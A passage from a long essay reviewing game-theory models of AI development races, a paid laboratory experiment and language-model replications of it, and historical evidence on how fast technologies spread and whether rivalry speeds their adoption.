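| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4.0 | pacing |

In the middle range, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh describe a case where a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would have got by racing immediately. That small difference is enough to make a firm that maximizes its payoff race.

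When the hazard is not constant, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable, and the same two cutoffs apply. Faster safety progress, more patient firms and greater danger all favour pacing. The starting point also matters, because a pause does not remove the danger from models already above the threshold, and the firms remain at risk until safety catches up. If the threshold is far enough behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, even though pacing from a level start would have been stable.

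These results assume that each firm sees what the other is doing. AI companies usually develop a model internally well before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing too. With the numbers in the table, their formula implies that firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 5.8 years at a hazard of 0.10, but only about one year at a hazard of 0.06. At 0.20 they can sustain it with any delay, and at 0.02 they can't sustain it even with no delay. Outside evaluators who work inside a company and report its progress could shorten the delay and make pacing easier to sustain.

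Transparency thus makes the race safer in this model, whereas it mostly made the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. This is because a firm in the newer model can respond to what it sees, and the prospect of a response deters cheating. That seems the more realistic assumption for AI companies, which revise their plans every few months. The newer model also assumes, less realistically, that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold lies. In practice, a company that thinks safety research is further along than its rival does will regard its own speed as pacing, while the rival will regard it as racing.

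### How much speed the contest adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster AI laboratories go when they compete than when one rule binds them all. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories devotes a fixed share of its compute to making its models more capable. When they race, that share is 50 per cent, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. The common rule that is best for the three together would cut the share to 0.06 per cent, stretch the takeoff to 69 months, and lower the probability of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

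The gap arises because a racing laboratory requires a much larger cut in hazard before it will wait a month. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which just offsets getting the reward a month later. A laboratory deciding alone counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed adds, so it requires 0.75 points. The risk of losing the prize for commercial leadership to a rival adds another 7.5 points. A racing laboratory therefore waits only if a month's delay removes about 8.3 points of hazard, 33 times what the common rule requires.

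The share of the gap in risk that is due to the contest for the prize depends on which of two causes is removed first. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory is first made to count all the hazard it adds, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. Because the two causes multiply each other, neither figure is the true one, and Gan also reports their average, 65 per cent. If the probability of catastrophe under racing is 25 per cent instead of 75, the average is 44 per cent, and the contest is no longer the larger cause.

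These numbers rest on judgements about a scenario. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs to the model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories use half their compute for research, and set the strength of the contest to match. When the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest produces that share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent, although these do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so one would expect them to be lower.

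The model's most important assumption is that safety knowledge grows month by month. Half of the normal rate of learning requires no dedicated compute. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow the laboratories down. The 69-month figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how large the effect of competition could be if waiting adds a lot to safety knowledge.

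Gan's comparisons of policies are more useful than the exact figures, though they depend on the same inputs. If one laboratory cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If every laboratory must spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5, racing laboratories put all the rest into research, and the risk is still 54 per cent. For this reason Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

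In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings about capabilities immediately, they would all slow down to the pace of the common rule without needing the rule. None could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each laboratory's research would also move the whole industry forward, and the laboratory would bear all the danger it added. Real publication is late and incomplete, and either failing brings back part of the race. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. Suleyman counts open research among the forces that make AI hard to contain. Both claims may be correct, because a policy that removes the reward for speed among three laboratories could also give many more people access to the technology.

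### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account from her university's school of public policy, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

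This changes what limits on compute can achieve. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger reverses at the critical size. With few firms, according to UChicago Harris, more resources can make the outcome safer because developers have enough for both speed and safety. It also says that if one firm credibly commits to caution, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down slightly when one laboratory holds back a great deal, but they may respond to small changes by speeding up if the prize is modest. A pledge by one company could therefore help, but the models don't justify relying on it.

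The bleakest result comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model first circulated in December 2025. Two players decide whether to be the first to deploy AGI. The system is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability p, and otherwise it causes a loss of D to both players. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

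follower: −(1 − p)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/p, however large the disaster. But the leader expects a net gain only if V exceeds (I + (1 − p)D)/p. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region. For example, if p is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 1,000, players deploy any system worth more than 12.5, although they expect a net gain only above 262.5. Doubling D raises the second threshold to 512.5 and leaves the first unchanged. A greater danger therefore widens the range in which players race at an expected loss, without slowing the race.

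A player who believes its system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and the rival's with probability 0.7, deploying first reduces its expected disaster losses by 100. That is ten times the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the system had no other value. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium, and it grows with the size of the disaster. Both players can believe that their own system is safer, though at least one of them must be wrong.

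Tan proposes liability for unsafe deployment and an agreement to share the prize. Sharing removes the incentive to deploy first. If the follower is guaranteed half of what a safe system earns, it does better than the leader, because only the leader pays for deployment. Liability is harder to make credible for the worst disasters, since there may be no court left to enforce it afterward, so it would have to work by deterring unsafe deployment beforehand.

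Tan concludes that danger does not deter racing, which contradicts Fudenberg and Koh, whose firms race less as the hazard rises. A disaster ruins everyone in both models, but they differ in what happens when a player holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster, so the follower's restraint makes nobody safer. This is like looking only at the column of the stag hunt table in which B races. Both of A's payoffs there include the loss of 2, so it cancels when A compares them, as would a loss of 2,000. Tan defends this restriction by saying that once a race has begun, the rival's acceleration is a given. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable when the risk outweighs the first mover's gain, as in the stag hunt.

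The defence is only partly convincing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are already racing or pacing when they choose, and they can still stop because each can see whether the other stops too. Tan also lets the chance of a safe system grow with research time, but he compares leader and follower at a single moment, so the players never weigh deploying now against both deploying later. His result applies best to a final stage in which a rival is about to deploy and nobody can reach or observe that rival. Earlier in a race, the risk of a disaster for both sides is a reason to seek an agreement.

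Each of these models shows the conditions under which competitive pressure prevails, but not whether those conditions hold. In the worked example, pacing is impossible at a hazard of 0.04 a year and possible at 0.06, and nobody can measure the hazard of advanced AI nearly that precisely. Nor has anyone measured how much a month of delay would improve safety or how much the first company to finish would gain. Using a race model to prove that AI cannot be contained would require estimates of these quantities from other sources. The models also assume that players work out their best reply and choose it, and experiments are needed to test whether people do this.

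## How people and language models behave in laboratory races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified AI race played for money. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched them in pairs. Each participant played a company competing for "technological supremacy".

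In every round, both players chose at the same moment between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player's company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also immediately earned more points. It earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe choice earned 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds and nobody knew which would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each.

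Players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Unsafe choices raised the risk. A player who chose unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who did so in half the rounds had half that chance. Losers kept their points from the rounds, however many unsafe choices they had made.

### What the payoffs favour

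Suppose that each player makes the same choice in every round. If p is the cap on the risk, a player can expect to earn

both safe: 50 + 9 × 1 = 59

safe against an unsafe rival: 9 × 0.6 = 5.4

unsafe against a safe rival: (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p)

both unsafe: (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − p)

Safe play by both players is an equilibrium if neither gains by switching to unsafe play. This requires 59 to be at least 121.6(1 − p), so p must be about 0.515 or more. Unsafe play by both is an equilibrium if 68(1 − p) is at least 5.4, so p must be about 0.921 or less. Unsafe play is therefore the only equilibrium when p is below 0.515, both are equilibria when p is between 0.515 and 0.921, and safe play is the only equilibrium when p is above 0.921.

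| Expected points | Cap 10% | Cap 60% | Cap 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe against unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

With a cap of 10 per cent, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does. Two unsafe players also earn slightly more than two safe ones, so the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. That advantage disappears once the cap exceeds about 13 per cent. With a cap of 60 or 90 per cent, the game is a stag hunt, in which safe play earns the most if the rival is safe too.

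Players can also react to each other. Someone who plays unsafe once and then copies the rival's last move will beat an always-safe rival by half a step. In a nine-round race with a cap of 90 per cent, this wins the prize at a risk of only 10 per cent, so always playing safe is never an equilibrium when such players are present. A player who starts safe and then copies an always-unsafe rival finishes half a step behind, but a loser faces no setback. Over nine rounds this player collects 16.6 points, against an expected 6.8 for playing unsafe from the start under the 90 per cent cap. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for both kinds of copying, unsafe play remained the equilibrium under the 60 per cent cap, while starting safe and then copying became the only equilibrium under the 90 per cent cap. In theory, then, the two groups should have behaved very differently.

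### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from presenting an unexpected result as one they had predicted. The data supported none of these hypotheses. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time under both the 60 and the 90 per cent cap. Their attitude to risk, measured beforehand by their choice of one of six gambles, did not predict how they played.

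The researchers added the group with the 10 per cent cap after the first results did not match their model. This group chose unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages but not in the regressions, which account for the players' backgrounds and the course of the race. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 67 of the 97 participants under the 10 per cent cap but only 24 of the 105 under the 60 per cent cap.

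People therefore played unsafe less often than the theory predicts under the lowest cap, and more often under the higher ones. Under the lowest cap, always playing unsafe did better than always playing safe, whether the rival always played safe or always played unsafe. People still chose safe more than a third of the time, which counts against a simple version of the maximal-use claim. Under the higher caps, two safe players earned at least twice as much as two unsafe players, yet people chose unsafe more than half the time. Some of this may be inattention, since a player choosing at random would choose unsafe half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. The model fits the data best when players copy a better strategy only slightly more often than a worse one. With stronger imitation, it predicts almost entirely unsafe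 play at 60 per cent and almost none at 90.

The more interesting findings are exploratory: the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe as if the rival had chosen safe. When the effect is allowed to vary with the state of the race, the estimate is about 1.8 in the basic case. In the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, it is about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

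Copying can spread safe play as well as risky play, since a player is more likely to make a safe move after the rival makes one. Fudenberg and Koh's firms depend on this kind of response when they pace each other. But the regressions don't show that one move caused the next, because the rival's last move was partly a reaction to the player's own earlier moves.

The finding about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, and each step of deficit raised them. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were none, is 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. It rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe choice, the effect reversed, and leaders became slightly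 more likely to take risks. The effect almost vanished when a player had just chosen safe and the rival unsafe, although one would expect that player to worry most about losing ground. When the regression estimates a single effect for all situations, position makes no clear difference. The data include only the players' choices, so "fear of falling behind" is an interpretation.

Participants whose first choice was unsafe had about a third higher odds of choosing unsafe in later rounds, though this estimate also weakens in the fullest regression. Together, these factors explain little of the variation in people's choices.

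Older studies give some evidence that people take risks to catch up, but only when catching up seems possible. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied weightlifters at the Olympic Games and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. Lifters must announce each weight before they attempt it, and a heavier weight is riskier. The announced weight rose by a total of 1.8 kilograms as an athlete's interim rank fell from first to sixth place, which is half the usual increase between attempts. Further down the ranking, the announced weight fell again, and below seventeenth place athletes took no more risk than the leader. These were professionals competing for medals and careers, so the pattern also occurs when the stakes are high.

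Laboratory patent races, in which players choose how much to invest rather than how much risk to take, give different results. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tied players invested the most, followed by leaders and then followers. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders invested no more than close followers, and that the gap between players mostly did not have the effect that theory predicted. A company that falls behind may therefore gamble, work harder or give up. The AI race experiment can't distinguish gambling from working harder, because its unsafe option was both faster and riskier.

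The experiment's stakes were also tiny. Participants received £2 for about twenty minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5. The prize for winning the race was worth £2. They could not talk to each other, sign an agreement or call in a regulator. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which cites the experiment, notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change how competition affects safety.

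A more basic difference is that one player's setback did not harm the other, and a player who came second was fully protected. In the race models, a disaster ruins everyone, including a company that held back. It is hard to say whether people would play more safely under those rules, because they would have a stronger reason to agree on restraint but less reason to hold back alone while a rival kept racing.

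### Language models as players

Companies may one day ask AI systems to advise on such decisions or make them. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three models from Google's Gemini Flash series, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The team, which included Fernández Domingos and Han, who ran the original experiment, compared 60 player records per model with 340 from the human participants.

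Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came close to that at 54 per cent, but GPT-5-nano did so only 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, while the Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. The models also responded differently to the cap on risk, as the shares of unsafe choices over whole races show. (The human figures leave out the first round, and each figure for a model comes from only ten races.)

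| Player | Cap 10% | Cap 60% | Cap 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply to the cap. It played unsafe on nearly every decision when the risk was low and on almost none when it was high. This is close to the best joint result for two copies of one player. Under the 10 per cent cap, each earns 61 points if both play unsafe and 59 if both play safe. Under the 90 per cent cap, each earns 7 if both play unsafe and 59 if both play safe. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled the human participants more in one respect, because its rival's last move was the best predictor of its next choice.

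The models also differed from people in their patterns of play, which the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns, which covered about 87 per cent of all records. Human participants showed all eleven. Three patterns covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average, but about half of its records fitted none of the eleven patterns. A model that resembles people on average can therefore still be a poor substitute for them in a simulation of an AI race.

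Adding competitors had no consistent effect. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually means more danger, but these races are a weak test of that prediction because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players.

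It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. The seven models in the main comparison may do much better, but sensible-looking moves alone don't show that they understood the game.

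When Pham and colleagues' instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the language models' unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitude to risk, however, had almost no connection with how they played. Whoever writes an AI adviser's instructions can therefore largely determine its advice, perhaps without meaning to.

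Research on military advice had already raised similar concerns. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Models were also sensitive to framing in the AI race game, but the newer ones fell on both sides of the human average, so a general warning that AI advisers are reckless would be too simple.

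Each model's play also varies little, so if many companies rely on the same model, its copies will tend to make the same mistake at the same time, as different managers would not. If the model is cautious, this similarity could help rivals to hold back together, as the two copies of Claude Opus 5 did under the high cap. A company with a cautious adviser might fare worse against a rival whose adviser favours speed, but games between copies of the same model can't test this.

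## How far and how fast past technologies spread

Writers who hold that useful technologies always spread tend to cite the printing press, the combustion engine, electricity and the computer, as Suleyman does. All four spread around the world, though most took longer than one might expect. Cars date from 1885, but the average country began to use them only around 1921. Electric power dates from 1882 and reached the average country around 1929, but one country in ten did not get it until 1953 or later. Personal computers spread faster, dating from 1973 and reaching the average country around 1987.

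These dates follow from estimates by Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* They used a dataset built by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, which covers 104 technologies in 161 countries over the past two hundred years. The printing press is too old to be included. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) had already found an average delay of 45 years between invention and adoption for fifteen technologies, with shorter delays for the newer ones.

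### Arrival and intensity of use

Older studies of diffusion counted adopters. Zvi Griliches, who started this line of research in 1957, measured the share of corn land in the American Midwest planted with hybrid seed. The share followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared a ceiling. Counting works for seed because a farmer either plants a field with it or doesn't. It works less well for telephones, since a country with one line between two ministries would count as an adopter, and so would a country with a telephone in every kitchen.

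Comin and Mestieri therefore worked with quantities, such as the number of telephone lines or the tonnes of steel from a type of furnace, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Leaving out their adjustments for income and labour costs, the curve they fitted to each country has the form

y = h + bt + c × ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of the quantity in use, t is the year and τ is the year of invention. D is the adoption lag, the number of years the technology took to reach the country, and h is the height of the curve. The numbers b and c are the same for all countries.

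The bend in the curve shows how long the lag was. If c is 1, the last term doubles the quantity between the first and second year after arrival, but adds only 5 per cent between the twentieth and the twenty-first. A country whose curve is still bending sharply must therefore have started recently, even if data for the first few years are missing. After several decades the lag hardly matters, and countries differ mainly in h. Comin and Mestieri convert h into an intensity of use relative to the average of seventeen rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan.

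| Technology | Invented | Average lag in years | Lag of the slowest tenth | Intensity in the average country (West = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 180 or more | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 92 or more | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 71 or more | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 65 or more | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 17 or more | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 9 or more | 47% |

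Four out of five of the 62 countries with usable estimates adopted the personal computer between 1984 and 1990, so it had arrived almost everywhere within 17 years. But the average country used it only 55 per cent as intensively as Western countries did, and a tenth of the countries used it 24 per cent as intensively or less. The gap in the number of computers was wider still. In the model, that number rises by about 3.6 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in intensity, so a country at 55 per cent would have only about an eighth as many computers as a Western economy of the same size, all else equal.

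Rich countries that compete in the same markets also differ widely in how much they use a technology. Ding and Dafoe (2023) calculate in *Engines of power* that the United States had nearly twice Japan's rate of computer use from 2000 to 2005, decades after the first personal computers.

These figures compare each country's use of a technology with the West's, so they don't measure how close anyone came to using it to the full. A country at 100 per cent matches the West, which may itself be far below the maximum. A low figure isn't evidence of restraint. A country may use few cars because it has few roads, because buyers can't get credit, or because an established industry has persuaded the government to tax imports. Comin and Mestieri don't try to separate these causes.

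### Shorter lags and a wider gap in use

The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has shortened everywhere, and it has shrunk fastest outside the West. Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach any other. For one invented in 1983, the figures are about 11 and 14 years. This supports the claim that tools spread, and now spread quickly.

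The gap in intensity, by contrast, widened. Countries outside the West used technologies invented in 1820 about 55 per cent as intensively as Western countries did, and the figure falls by about half a per cent for each later year of invention. Without the model's correction for late arrival, the decline is somewhat slower. However, the year of invention explains only 11 per cent of the variation. Comin and Mestieri mention that the data could also reflect a single drop around 1860, although a steady decline fits slightly better. The gap was wider for cars, telephones and tractors than for personal computers and the internet, which came later.

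Partial use seems to have held back incomes outside the West. In the model, if non-Western countries had kept using technologies as intensively, relative to the West, as they did before industrialization, the ratio of incomes would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820. Instead, the gap in income per person grew almost fourfold. The selection argument implies that countries that fall this far behind will copy the leaders or disappear, but most of these countries copied the leaders only in part and still exist.

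*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that use of a typical technology varies between countries about five times as much as income per person does. It also found that the same countries tend to rank high for one technology after another. This suggests that use of a tool depends heavily on the country, not just on the advantage the tool offers.

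More recent figures give more support to the idea that use catches up. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the analysis to 31 technologies, including newer digital ones and renewable energy, for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The average lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. Developing economies still use technologies only about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced economies do, but the gap appears to be closing for technologies from after 2000. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* attributes the speed of the latest technologies to digital networks that already reach most of the world. It is less certain that the gap in use is closing than that lags have shortened, because it takes decades of data to see where a country's use levels off,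 and these technologies are barely two decades old.

### Does rivalry between states speed adoption?

The figures so far show that technologies spread, but not that competition was the cause. Helen Milner, a political scientist, and Sondre Solstad, a data journalist, tested this directly in *Technological change and the international system*. They start by observing that new technology usually hurts somebody. Canal owners lose money to railways, and taxi drivers to ride-hailing apps, and the losers ask the government to block the newcomer. A government that feels safe can agree, but one that fears a foreign challenge has more reason to overrule them. Challenges should be more common when power is evenly spread among states, because a clearly weaker state will usually back down.

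To measure how evenly power was spread, Milner and Solstad used each state's share of the world's population, city population, military spending, soldiers, energy use, and iron and steel. If π is a state's average share and n is the number of states, the concentration of power is

C = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

If two states have equal strength, C is 0. If one has 90 per cent of the resources, C is 0.8, and if one has everything, C is 1. For the whole world, C ranged from about 0.22 to 0.42 between 1820 and 2008. Milner and Solstad compared C with the yearly growth in per-person use of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the leading country, so that a decline in telegrams after the telephone arrived would not look like resistance to progress.

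Use grew by 4.26 per cent a year when concentration was average, and by 5.6 per cent when it was one standard deviation lower. At the faster rate, use per person doubles about four years sooner. The effect is larger than that of a civil war or a change of political regime. It is about a fifth larger when televisions and cash machines are left out, as one would expect if fear of rivals is the cause, because neither would do much to help a country withstand an attack.

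The main regression has more than 82,000 observations, but they provide less evidence than that many normally would, because concentration has only one value per year for the whole world. Anything else that changed worldwide over the same decades could produce a similar pattern. Milner and Solstad therefore repeated the test with 188 yearly averages, and the relationship held. But when they controlled for the world's average level of democracy, the estimated effect shrank by about a third. The effect remained in many other checks, including controls for the Cold War and the pace of invention.

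The order of events also fits. Past changes in concentration help predict later adoption, while past adoption doesn't help predict concentration. Economists call this Granger causality, and Milner and Solstad point out that it establishes only a sequence in time. They also acknowledge that a state's power is hard to separate from the technology it uses, and that linking governments' decisions to shifts in world power would require finer data. A more local measure of threat, the growth of military spending by neighbours and great powers, had only a very small effect. This is slightly at odds with the theory, since a government should worry most about rivals who can reach it.

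Milner and Solstad illustrate the mechanism with the Swedish railways. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament rejected proposals to fund railways. Opponents warned, among other things, that trains would spread cholera, and private attempts to raise the money failed. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and parliament soon approved large public investments. A future finance minister, Johan August Gripenstedt, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent of government revenue on building them. Politicians had known for years that trains could carry troops, but defence now seemed more urgent. However, the worldwide concentration of power had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, which by Milner and Solstad's estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. The war is a simpler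 explanation for parliament's change of mind than the worldwide distribution of power.

This is fairly good evidence that rivalry speeds up the spread of technology, but it doesn't show that rivalry is necessary. The same estimates imply that use still grew by about 2.9 per cent a year when concentration was one standard deviation above average. The pressure from rivals can also be weak for a long time. Sweden did without railways for decades, although its neighbours were armed and the technology was available.

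Milner and Solstad expect their theory to apply less well to the most advanced technologies and to those at the core of military power, such as missile guidance or the machines that make computer chips. States try to keep these technologies from others, which is easier when a few states hold most of the power. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Concentrated power may therefore slow diffusion in two ways, by reducing demand for new technology and by making it easier to restrict supply.

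### Why armies were slow to use electricity

Competition should force armies, if anyone, to use a tool to the full, because an army that falls behind may be destroyed. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that adoption depends on how much money an innovation requires and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. A navy that wants aircraft carriers, for example, needs a large budget and must promote pilots over officers who have spent their careers on battleships. A force that lacks the money, or whose leaders resist the reorganisation, may adopt even a very useful innovation late or not at all.

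Ding and Dafoe studied general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving, have uses in almost every industry, and deliver their full benefits only after people have changed many other things to suit them. Factory owners, for instance, had to rearrange their machines to benefit fully from electric motors. American industry did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb.

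Armed forces took about as long to adopt electrical technology. They got searchlights, electrically fired guns, telephones and radio, rather than the electric rays of destruction that writers in the 1890s had expected. Even the quickest armies and navies did not use the important devices widely until just before the First World War. Others took until the 1920s or 1930s, or until after the Second World War. Despite an intense naval arms race, the United States Navy, which could have begun using radio in 1899, did not fully integrate it for another 15 years because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

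Even a determined government may fail to adopt a technology fully, as Russia's did with electricity. The Russian military trained scientists, paid for research and subsidised electrical firms, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn about its electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and too few engineers, and when the First World War cut off imports, its factories could not make the missing parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, the Russian army had too little signal equipment and too few people who could encrypt messages. The Germans learned its marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

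To test whether Russia was simply too poor or too badly organised to adopt anything new, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which appeared in the same period but need only a narrow group of specialists. Russia came much closer to Britain in this field. It launched the world's first minelaying submarine in 1912, and its newest boats were as good as the best foreign ones. General backwardness therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the weakness of the civilian electrical industry was probably a large part of it.

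Ding and Dafoe admit that they rely on a single general-purpose technology, electricity. AI differs from it in important ways; some AI systems, for example, act on their own. Ding and Dafoe nevertheless doubt forecasts that AI will transform military power within ten to twenty years. They also disagree with Horowitz, who has suggested that because commercial firms are developing AI, it may spread quickly among armed forces and narrow the gaps between them. Both sides may be partly right. Software travels over networks that already exist, so AI can reach an army much faster than electricity did. But the army must still retrain its people and change its procedures, and faster networks do little to speed that up. Dafoe's own theory of competition is consistent with this delay.

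### Technologies missing from the data

All of these datasets consist of technologies that succeeded. Comin and Mestieri chose their 25 because records existed for both rich and poor countries, and Milner and Solstad chose their 20 because many countries used them. An invention that a few firms tried and dropped leaves no adoption curve to fit, so the estimates can't show how many inventions failed to spread.

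Comin and Mestieri assume that their 25 technologies are representative of everything invented in the period. That may be acceptable for explaining incomes, which depend mostly on the technologies people used. But it doesn't help estimate how likely a new tool is to spread at all, which would require counting the tools that failed to spread too. The average lags similarly leave out countries that never adopted a technology, because those countries have no lag to measure.

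The selection problem matters less for comparisons among successful technologies. Russia electrified its army later than Britain did, and most countries used cars far less than the West did. Both facts hold however many inventions have vanished. The selection problem also doesn't explain why adoption was faster when power was more evenly spread, unless the technologies missing from the data would have shown a different pattern.

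## Technologies that people held back

Statistics on how technologies spread leave out the ones people decided against, so evidence of restraint has to come from individual cases. Restraint here means deciding not to develop or deploy a technology that seemed to offer an advantage. To count against the claim that competition forces people to use every tool to the full, a case must involve a technology that would have worked and someone able to use it who stood to gain. How people enforced the restraint and how long it lasted also matter, because a method that stopped one technology may not work against another.

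### Large gains that few could keep

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, collects examples of what it calls resisted technological temptations. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where someone might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but left it alone because of harms that would not have affected them directly. Jeffrey Heninger studied three such cases for the group.

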